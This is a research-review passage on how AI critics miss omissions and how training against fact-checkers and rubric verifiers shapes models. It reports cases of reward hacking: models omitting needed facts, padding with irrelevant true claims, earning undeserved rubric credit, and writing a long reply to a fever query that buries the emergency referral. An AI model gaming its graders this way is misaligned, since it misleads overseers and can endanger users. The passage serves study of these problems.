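
The most informative comparison of the two kinds of flaw comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of the scribes' errors, though these shares may be high only because the scribes made few errors of other kinds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model acting as a judge would notice such omissions.

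The researchers first corrected a set of consultation notes by checking them against the transcripts. Then they made faulty copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The judge assessed each note after reading it alongside the transcript.

One test measured how often the judge scored the faulty copy below the original. Ties counted as half, so guessing would get 50 percent. Eight versions of the judge got 79 to 94 percent when the fault was added or altered content, and 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission.

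In practice, a critic sees one note and has no intact copy for comparison. The version that scored best on the first test flagged 8.3 percent of the notes that had an omission and 6.5 percent of the good notes, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Fox and colleagues also ran this version on a separate collection of medical texts in which physicians had marked the incorrect statements. There it could catch 51 percent of the faulty texts with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The contrast is large, although the tasks differ because the second collection has no transcripts.

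Changing the instructions helped only a little. One judge's prompt stated that omissions are not errors, and deleting that line did not help. Adding a request to report omissions raised the share of omissions the judge flagged from 13 to 26 percent, but it still flagged 12 percent of the good notes.

The choice of model mattered more. With one of the same prompts, a judge from Google's Gemini family flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions and fewer than 4 percent of good ones. Unlike the main judge, it also had time to reason. When the main judge got a large reasoning budget, its result on the comparison test rose from 57 to 67 percent for omissions, but its result for false content rose too, so reasoning did not close the gap between omissions and false content.

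Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors. Both rates are low, but because they are similar, a writer has no special reason to prefer omissions.

### Turning an absence into a list of questions

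Fox and colleagues got better results when they had the judge check for specific facts instead of asking it whether anything was missing. A model that reads only the transcript lists the facts that matter, and an audit removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then looks for each remaining fact in the note. It can answer a question like "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" by searching the text.

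The system flags a note if a critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6 percent of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent. An automatic search for better prompts had independently found the same approach. With the best prompt from that search, a single judge lists the facts and then checks them. Given enough time to reason, that judge caught 36.9 percent of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2 percent.

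Most of the benefit came from making the judge give a definite answer on every fact. When the judge received the list but still gave one overall score, the improvement was only about a third as large. The method also requires a checker that doesn't mark facts as present when the note lacks them.

The list method may have had an advantage in this test, because Fox and colleagues also used lists of facts to build the test notes. To address this, they had a physician review ten notes on which the list method and the ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the list method on all ten, but was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample. On notes from commercial scribes, the benchmark's cut-off scores no longer worked and needed resetting.

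Unlike a false statement, which is an error in almost any document, a missing fact is an error only if the reader needed it, so a critic that looks for omissions also has to decide which ones matter. Every note rightly leaves out most of the conversation. When Fox and colleagues widened the rule to include less important facts, it caught 59 percent of the faulty notes but also flagged 36 percent of the good ones. Importance is also hard to grade consistently. Two models that graded facts without guidance agreed barely more often than chance, though a written grading guide improved their agreement considerably.

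These measurements can replace the invented rates in the earlier rule, by which the policy includes a claim when *p* > *d*/(*d* + *q*). If the critic catches 51 percent of false claims (*d*) and 8 percent of omissions (*q*), the threshold is 0.86 and the policy still drops two of its five claims. If *q* rises to 37 percent, the threshold falls to 0.58 and the policy includes all five. The calculation is rough because the rates come from different texts and the rule ignores false alarms. But it suggests that a critic can miss most omissions and still remove much of the incentive to omit, provided it isn't far better at catching errors than omissions.

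That may require two critics, because on the comparison test the list method scored only 66 percent for added or altered content, while the best ordinary judge scored 94 percent.

The list method has a more serious limitation. Real notes contain repeated information, and in some test notes a second mention of the deleted fact remained under another heading. The rule based on critical facts flagged none of these notes. The single-prompt judge flagged 7 percent of them, compared with 53 percent of notes where no trace of the fact remained.

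A doctor who reads only the section where the fact belongs will miss it, though these critics are right in a sense, since the fact is still in the note. A model trained against such a critic could avoid its criticism by mentioning the permit once, on page three, after the savings.

### What each kind of flaw requires

Of the flaws in these experiments, the surviving mention is the closest to a flaw of framing. None of the experiments involved planting a slanted emphasis or a badly chosen approach, so they provide no detection rates for either. To object to a slant, a critic has to compare the weight the whole output gives a fact with the weight the source warrants. A critic can fault a strategy more easily after seeing an alternative answer. For example, a critic who has seen a plan to split the battery orders between two suppliers can easily ask why the memo never considers splitting them.

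The rates below come from different models, texts and tolerances for false alarms, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Flaw | What the critic needs | Measured detection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement in a medical text | Domain knowledge, or a source to check against | 51%, with 10% false alarms | Fox and colleagues |
| Faulty argument about code that reaches the wrong verdict | Domain knowledge | 60% (programmers) | Recchia and colleagues |
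| Faulty argument about code that reaches the right verdict | Domain knowledge and a check of every step | 26% (programmers) | Recchia and colleagues |
| Planted inaccuracy or omission in a summary | Source text | 27% for people alone, 45% with model critiques | Saunders and colleagues |
| Deleted lines | Source text | Best F1 of 71 overall, and 40 on code changes | Fu and colleagues |
| Missing fact, when the critic gives one overall score | Source text | 8% with 6.5% false alarms; about 20% with under 4% for a Gemini judge | Fox and colleagues |
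| Missing fact, when the critic checks a list | Source text and a judgement of which facts matter | 25% with 2.7% false alarms, or 37% with 6.2% | Fox and colleagues |
| Fact missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere | Source text, the whole output, and knowledge of where readers look | 0 to 7% with a list | Fox and colleagues |
| Bug spread over many lines | The whole program | No rate | – |
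| Slanted framing | Source text and the whole output | No rate | – |
| Poor overall strategy | The whole output, domain knowledge and an alternative answer | No rate | – |

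## What happens to a model rewarded for avoiding false claims?

Fact-checking is probably the best place to look for displacement, because critics catch false claims much more often than omissions, and researchers have trained models against automatic fact-checkers since at least 2023. Some of these models learned to make fewer false claims and more true ones, while others left out information the reader needed or filled their answers with off-topic facts.

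### What the checkers measure

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later checkers follow. A language model splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and the checker looks in Wikipedia for support for each one. The score is the percentage of facts with support. Splitting matters because one sentence often mixes true and false claims, as 40 percent of the sentences did in biographies ChatGPT wrote.

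VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) handles more kinds of text. It ignores opinions, advice and fiction, searches Google for each remaining claim, and has a model mark the claim as supported or unsupported. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, 55 percent had support, only 3 percent conflicted with the evidence, and the results were inconclusive for the other 42 percent. A policy trained against this checker therefore loses points for true but obscure claims as well as for false ones.

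Both checkers measure *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that hold up. They are much worse at measuring *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes, because that requires a list of the relevant facts. FActScore ignores recall and skips any question the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. They also found that models make more errors later in a biography, so a model can raise its score by stopping early.

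VeriScore estimates recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims that the tested models make on that type of question. Only the number of supported claims affects this score, so if K is 20, twenty true statements about Mary's half-brother earn full recall. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call targets like K brittle. They extract reference facts from retrieved documents, rate each fact's importance, and check which ones the answer covers. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) also compares answers with background documents.

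Such work is rare. For *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026), Ehud Reiter searched the papers from two large conferences on language technology held in 2025. At ACL, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination", the usual term for false or invented statements, and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, 64 mentioned "hallucination" and one mentioned "omission". In an archive of papers up to early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. A keyword search misses papers that call the problem "recall" or "coverage", so the real imbalance is probably smaller. But omissions can matter more than false claims. Reiter cites a study of 100 real medical cases in which language models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23 percent of cases. Omissions accounted for 76 percent of those responses.

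### Early training against fact-checkers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with FActScore, and trained the model to favour the more accurate answer in each pair. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. In biographies by a small Llama-2 model, wrong facts fell from 5.2 to 2.0 per answer, while correct facts rose from 12.2 to 17.1. Correct facts also rose slightly in its answers to medical questions. In a relevance check, essentially every fact in the biographies was about the right person.

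The style of the trained Llama-2 model's answers did change. GPT-4 rated them as less conversational in 66 percent of 32 comparisons, and one published example gave accurate facts out of chronological order. These drawbacks are small, but FActScore would not have detected larger ones of the same kind.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of instructions and reported less favourable results. Training a 70-billion-parameter model only on factual preferences cut wrong facts in biographies from 26.8 to 23.9, but correct facts also fell, from 21.1 to 19.8. In comparisons with a model trained to follow instructions, a judge preferred this model's answers only 41 percent of the time. Training on both goals raised that figure to 52 percent and produced fewer errors than instruction training alone. The combined model also gave shorter answers about an obscure actress, which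 seems appropriate because it probably knew little about her.

### An answer about immigration law

In the studies by Tian and Lin, the model learned from a fixed set of answer pairs. In August 2025, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* went further and put the fact-checker inside the training loop, where it scored each new answer as the policy changed. The reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·[preferred to a reference answer]

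where F again counts the supported claims and T all claims. The three terms reward precision, detail and being preferred to the original model's answer, and the weights on the last two are small. With λ at 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison is worth as much as ten percentage points of precision. An answer in the wrong format simply gets −1.

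The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, and the hard portions of Factory and FactBench. They also removed parts of the reward to see what each part did. They used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
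|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the model was rewarded for precision alone, precision rose by 24.7 points and the number of supported claims rose too. The comparison therefore doesn't show the shorter, less detailed answers that the paper warns this reward produces. The added 1 in the denominator, which penalises very short answers, may have helped. Detail did fall in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate the most accurate of ten sampled answers. Supported claims dropped from 23.5 to 17.5, but reinforcement learning then more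 than reversed the loss.

The precision-only model's answers became less relevant. GPT-4o preferred them just 43.5 percent of the time, and the researchers suspect that the model had added facts with little bearing on the question. In an early experiment, they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A fact-checker gives this answer an excellent score, though it contains almost no information about Wildes.

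Adding a reward for detail made the problem worse. The model could earn it with general statements that were easy to get right, so precision and detail both went up while the win rate fell to 36.9 percent. Replacing the detail term with the preference term raised the win rate to 54.4 percent. Precision was only 1.6 points lower than the precision-only model's, so the irrelevant material was not necessary for accuracy.

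The model seems to have replaced false claims with irrelevant ones, but nobody counted the irrelevant facts. The win rate also reflects tone and structure, and GPT-4o was judging how well answers followed instructions, so it may have given little credit for halving the errors. No human readers checked the results.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, later tried this kind of training on four models, using a score that combines precision with VeriScore's rough estimate of recall. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 and Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2, while two smaller Qwen3 models fell by less than a point. Training the models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong lowered all four scores much more, from above 60 to between 24 and 44.

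### How many true claims does a false one cost?

The losses are larger when one error cancels the whole reward. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, cutting an answer from twenty claims to ten raises its chance of earning the point from 36 to 60 percent.

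That is roughly what happened. The table below compares true and unsupported claims per answer before and after training. The counts for Wang and colleagues are from the version of their training that checked only the final answer, and come from multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct.

| Training | Test | True claims | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2 | Biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
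| *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, precision only | Six benchmarks | 23.5 → 30.0 | 22.1 → 10.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, factual preferences only | Biographies | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), yes-or-no reward | Biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025), Qwen3-4B | Biographies | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025), Qwen3-4B | LongFact | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

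On LongFact, the model dropped about five true claims for every unsupported one. Its claims were already right 90 percent of the time, so there was little error to remove. On biographies, where most of its claims had been wrong, it dropped far fewer true claims for every unsupported one. A version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning kept more true claims, with 14.3 on LongFact and 6.1 on biographies, which is more than before training.

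*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* shows that a yes-or-no reward need not have this effect. Its model wrote less than half as many claims per biography but lost almost none of the true ones. It may matter that Wang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which left their model freer to shorten its answers, while Tian and colleagues and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* kept it.

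The answers shrank partly because the model refused some questions. The share of biographies with no unsupported claims rose from 5 to 44 percent, but this measure counts a refusal as fully correct, and the trained model refused about 30 percent of the questions. Refusals could therefore account for most of the gain. The fact-checker was not the only cause of these refusals, because the same training also gave a small reward for refusing short questions.

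Another model, MiMo-7B, gave steeply fewer wrong answers to short trivia questions over the first 40 training steps, while its correct answers barely increased until later. We would expect this order if deleting a claim is easier than finding out the truth.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore detail. One was a bonus for answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's. It had little effect, perhaps because the judge kept choosing short, accurate answers. The other was a bonus based on the number of claims, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

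### Were the missing facts needed?

A drop in the number of claims shows a trade-off between precision and detail, but it cannot establish that flaws have moved elsewhere, because a missing fact is a flaw only if the reader needed it. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to establishing this by giving each question a checklist of points that a useful answer should cover. Two language models wrote the checklists and a third merged them. One version of the training rewarded an answer only if it had no unsupported sentences, so the checklist did not affect the reward.

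For Qwen3-4B, this training raised the share of answers without unsupported sentences from 21 to 41 percent, but the coverage score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. About 70 percent of that fall comes from biographies written without a reference text. Coverage on those collapsed in every trained version, including one rewarded only for coverage, so avoiding unsupported claims can't explain the collapse. The fall from 0.60 to 0.43 on questions about a supplied document is better evidence that the model left information out. Average coverage hardly changed on the other two benchmarks.

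The evidence is stronger for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its coverage fell from 0.36 to either 0.16 or 0.22. The exact figure is uncertain because the paper's summary and detailed results appear to swap the labels of two rewards, but either way, coverage fell on all four benchmarks according to both judge models. It fell even though the researchers had added a penalty for very short answers, which they did because the model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs.

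Another version of the DeepSeek model shows that these omissions could have been avoided without losing accuracy. Half of its reward came from covering the checklist and half from avoiding unsupported sentences. Roughly 50 percent of its answers were fully supported, about the same as for the models trained without checklists, but its coverage was higher, at 0.46. The training and test checklists came from the same process, which probably inflates this coverage score.

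This is the best evidence that penalising false claims can create omissions, because the missing points were marked as useful on the checklist and a similar model without the same pressure included more of them. The irrelevant facts in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* are weaker evidence of displacement, and a count of missing true claims would not have revealed them. The shorter answers in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues and the small loss of correct facts in *FLAME* establish only a trade-off. Tian and colleagues and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found large reductions in error with little or no loss of true content, so this kind of training risks omissions but does not inevitably cause them.

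## What happens to a model rewarded for meeting a checklist?

In one of the fact-checking experiments, a checklist that supplied half of the reward kept a model from leaving out useful points. Developers also train models on checklists alone, as two 2026 studies did with medical questions. In both, the models' answers covered more of the right material but became about three to four times as long and, according to judges who did not see the checklist, worse overall. The explanation given in one study is what the checklists lacked, and in the other it is the way the points add up.

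### The share of the points

The usual rubric reward divides the weighted sum of an answer's scores by the total weight, which gives the share of the available points that the answer earns:

R = (w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_K·s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Each score s is either 1 or 0. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points and an answer meets the first two, R is 0.75. When a criterion describes something to avoid, some versions award its points to answers that avoid it, and others subtract points from answers that don't.

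An answer can earn a high R without deserving it. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. The answer may also fail the most important criterion but make up the points on minor ones.

### When the verifier is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, was designed to separate the verifier's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. Each run used one of two verifiers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

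The three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also served as a panel that regraded the policy's answers with the same rubrics. The panel did not influence training, so any gap between its score and the verifier's score comes from the verifier.

To track that gap, the researchers defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

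exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40 percent. This measure is conservative because a credit counts as deserved if even one judge accepts it.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
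| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

The policy still improved. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277. A policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Training longer against the weak verifier therefore undid about a fifth of the HealthBench gain.

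The two verifiers looked much more alike when the researchers compared their judgments with those of human experts. On a 100-point scale that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, yet GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a modest difference in accuracy can matter so much. When a verifier grades a fixed set of answers, its mistakes only add noise, but in training any systematic mistake becomes an incentive. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the same kind of exploitation by building known biases into a judge.

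### What the false credits were for

The Scale AI researchers collected 53,447 false credits from their four main runs. One language model described in a sentence how the verifier had gone wrong each time, and another sorted the descriptions into groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36 percent).** The criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- **Unstated content (35 percent).** The verifier credited a claim that the answer only implied, or one that lacked the required reason or qualification.
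- **Loose matching (29 percent).** The answer was on the right topic, or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the point the criterion asked for.

About 70 percent of the false credits went to answers that lacked something the criterion required. This fits the finding that language models are bad at noticing what is missing. If a criterion requires an answer to recommend a scan and explain why, a policy can often earn the points by recommending the scan without explaining why.

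However, the mix of mistakes barely changed during training and was almost the same for both verifiers. The policy produced more of every kind, whereas one learning to search for its verifier's blind spots would probably have relied increasingly on the mistakes that were easiest to exploit.

The false credits also don't prove that omissions increased. An answer that meets half of a criterion may have replaced one that met none of it, in which case the omission shrank, even though the verifier wrongly marked the criterion as fully met. The 70 percent figure is good evidence that the score exaggerated the policy's progress, but it isn't evidence of displacement.

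### A warning sign inside the policy

Regrading every answer with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper sign that real progress had stopped. Their *self-internalization gap* needs only the policy itself:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to those answers with the rubric in view.
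3. Calculate it again for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

The gap is negative as long as the rubric changes what the policy would write, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when that score peaked. The training verifier's score kept rising until or near the end of the run, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked.

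A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop a run with a weak verifier. But the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the answers got worse in ways the rubric hardly covered.

### A better verifier and worse answers

The evidence for this comes from judges who did not have the rubric. For 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

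| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On this scale, a 5 for factual correctness means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so the trained model made roughly one more wrong claim per answer. The average answer also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As answers to a given prompt met more of the rubric, they contained more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of wrong claims stayed about the same. The model seems to have added material about as reliable as what it usually writes.

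*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces this to an imbalance in the rubrics. *Presence-based criteria* reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a summary, while *absence-based criteria* reward it for being free of something, such as errors or invented details. Among nearly 13,000 criteria, the presence-based ones carried 90.2 percent of the weight and the absence-based ones 8.6 percent. Training raised the success rate on presence-based criteria from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the rate on absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The researchers point out that listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

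This is nearly the reverse of the problem with fact-checkers, which penalise errors and mostly ignore omissions. The earlier rule for when a policy should include a claim roughly illustrates the difference. If omitting a true claim is penalised ten times as heavily as including a false one, which is about the ratio of the two groups' weights, the policy should include any claim with more than a 9 percent chance of being true.

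Still, the 78.4 percent figure probably overstates how much worse the answers became. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. Judges who follow those instructions will tend to favor the original model.

The evidence for this explanation is also only correlational. The researchers trained each combination of subject and verifier once, and they did not add absence-based criteria to see whether the harm went away. They also tested the trained medical model on HealthBench, where its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. They link this smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 percent of their weight to absence-based criteria. Those rubrics can't explain these ratings, because the model had trained on the same unbalanced rubrics as before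 and the judges did not see HealthBench's. The difference must come from the questions.

Better verification reduced the damage. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

### "My baby has a fever"

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal and explains it differently. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with three runs for each main method. For medicine, they measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

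Training on the usual sum of points raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, well over half of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps, so the problem was not that training went on too long.

One test user writes only "My baby has a fever." One physician criterion says the answer should refer the parent to emergency care, briefly enough that the referral doesn't get lost. The other says it should ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained model's reply is 10,890 characters long and fails both criteria.

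An invented 50-point checklist for answers about a baby's fever shows how adding up points could encourage this. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to ask the baby's age and say when a fever needs a doctor at once. Two more, worth 5 points each, require specific warning signs. The other six, also worth 5 points each, cover home care, such as fluids, light clothing and how to take a temperature.

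A short answer that handles the urgency properly and gives both warning signs earns 20 points, a score of 0.4. A long answer that skips the 10-point criterion but meets all the others earns 40 points, a score of 0.8. Training reinforces the long answer, even though the verifier scored both answers correctly and the checklist includes the most important item.

Real policies are also pushed toward the long answer because it takes less clinical reasoning. A small model often misjudges how urgent a case is, but it can easily add a reminder to drink fluids.

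### Testing the incentive before training

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test which changes affected the reward, which has a maximum of 100. Naming a specific checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while naming only the general topic had no clear effect. Recommending a risky test that the patient did not need changed the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Both effects are too small to distinguish from noise, because rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points.

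An answer that lost its key advice but gained one medical term could therefore score about six points higher. The test takes little compute and no training, and running it would have shown the developers in advance roughly what the policy later learned.

### Making the points depend on each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a replacement called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

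S = s₁·s₂·…·s_n

The reward is then the share of groups that count, with each group weighted by the sum of its criteria's weights. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria and the chances of meeting them are independent. Under the ordinary sum, meeting one criterion always earns a quarter of the group's weight. Under ProRubric, meeting one earns 73 percent of the group's weight on average if the policy meets each of the other three 90 percent of the time, but only 3 percent if it meets each of them 30 percent of the time.

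ProRubric also rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends in a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the whole group fail. One training prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four paragraphs, and an answer fails the one about emergencies if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads each paragraph and gives a single verdict.

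In the edit test, when the original criteria were grouped but not rewritten, answers no longer gained points for naming an item. With ProRubric's failure clauses, the needless test lowered scores by 5.8 points. Deleting the key advice still lowered scores by only 0.8 points with grouping alone and 2.2 with ProRubric. Many of the untrained model's answers probably failed the relevant group already, so they had few points left to lose.

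The following results are for the 4-billion-parameter medical model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
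| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Sum, plus one appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Compared with the ordinary sum, ProRubric improved appropriateness by 10.8 points and also raised coverage. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," the model trained with ProRubric wrote a 5,277-character response that met both physician criteria.

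The controls rule out several simpler explanations, some more firmly than others:

- **Length.** Halving the maximum length made answers 42 percent shorter and hardly changed appropriateness. But they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may matter below that point.
- **Weights.** The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave none to formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve.
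- **The KL penalty.** This is the penalty for moving away from the original model. A strong one restored most of the appropriateness under the ordinary sum, but also gave up most of the gain in coverage. A weaker penalty combined with ProRubric did better, with 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.
- **The judge.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the scores in the table. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order, although it scored them all much lower. A judge from the same family as the training verifier saw appropriateness fall only from 78.0 to 69.8, so the size of the fall depends heavily on who is judging.

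The training data did not cause the problem either. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate answers supplied with the dataset, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. This copy reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on coverage. Selecting answers once by rubric score was evidently harmless, at least when the model only had to imitate them. The problem arose when training let the model keep adjusting its answers to the score.

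ProRubric is only a partial fix, because its appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Its answers are also about 9,800 characters long, compared with 3,000 before training. The invented fever checklist shows one reason. If the urgency criterion and the two warning signs form one group worth 20 points, and the home-care tips form another worth 30, the short answer still earns 0.4 and the long one now earns 0.6. The long answer's lead is smaller, but it still wins because points are added across groups.

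### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic?

The answer about the baby's fever fits both explanations. Adding up the checklist scores may have let minor tips make up for a missing decision, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues. But the answer also failed a criterion about burying the referral in words, and if the training checklist had no such criterion, the checklist is at fault.

The best evidence on what caused the loss comes from experiments that added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. When scores were summed as usual, this item raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. Grouping the original criteria, without changing their wording, raised it by 8.9. Each change alone recovered about 30 percent of the appropriateness lost in training, and ProRubric with the extra criterion recovered about 60 percent. In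 this setting, the missing criterion and the method of combining scores mattered about equally, and neither accounts for the whole loss.

The researchers do not count the extra criterion as part of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the physician criteria in the test. Excluding it is sensible when proposing a method, but the overlap makes the result more relevant to the dispute, which is about what happens when something missing from a rubric is added. The training verifier applied the criterion badly. A second model reviewed a sample of cases in which the untrained model's answer had failed the criterion, and classified 52 percent of those verdicts as unjustified. Training with a verifier that applied it well might have achieved more.

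Some of the evidence for bad arithmetic could have other explanations. A judge who gives one overall score can mark an answer down for padding even if no criterion mentions it. ProRubric's failure clauses add new requirements, so they partly repair the checklist too. The best test is therefore the version that only groups the original criteria, and its results support the argument about arithmetic.

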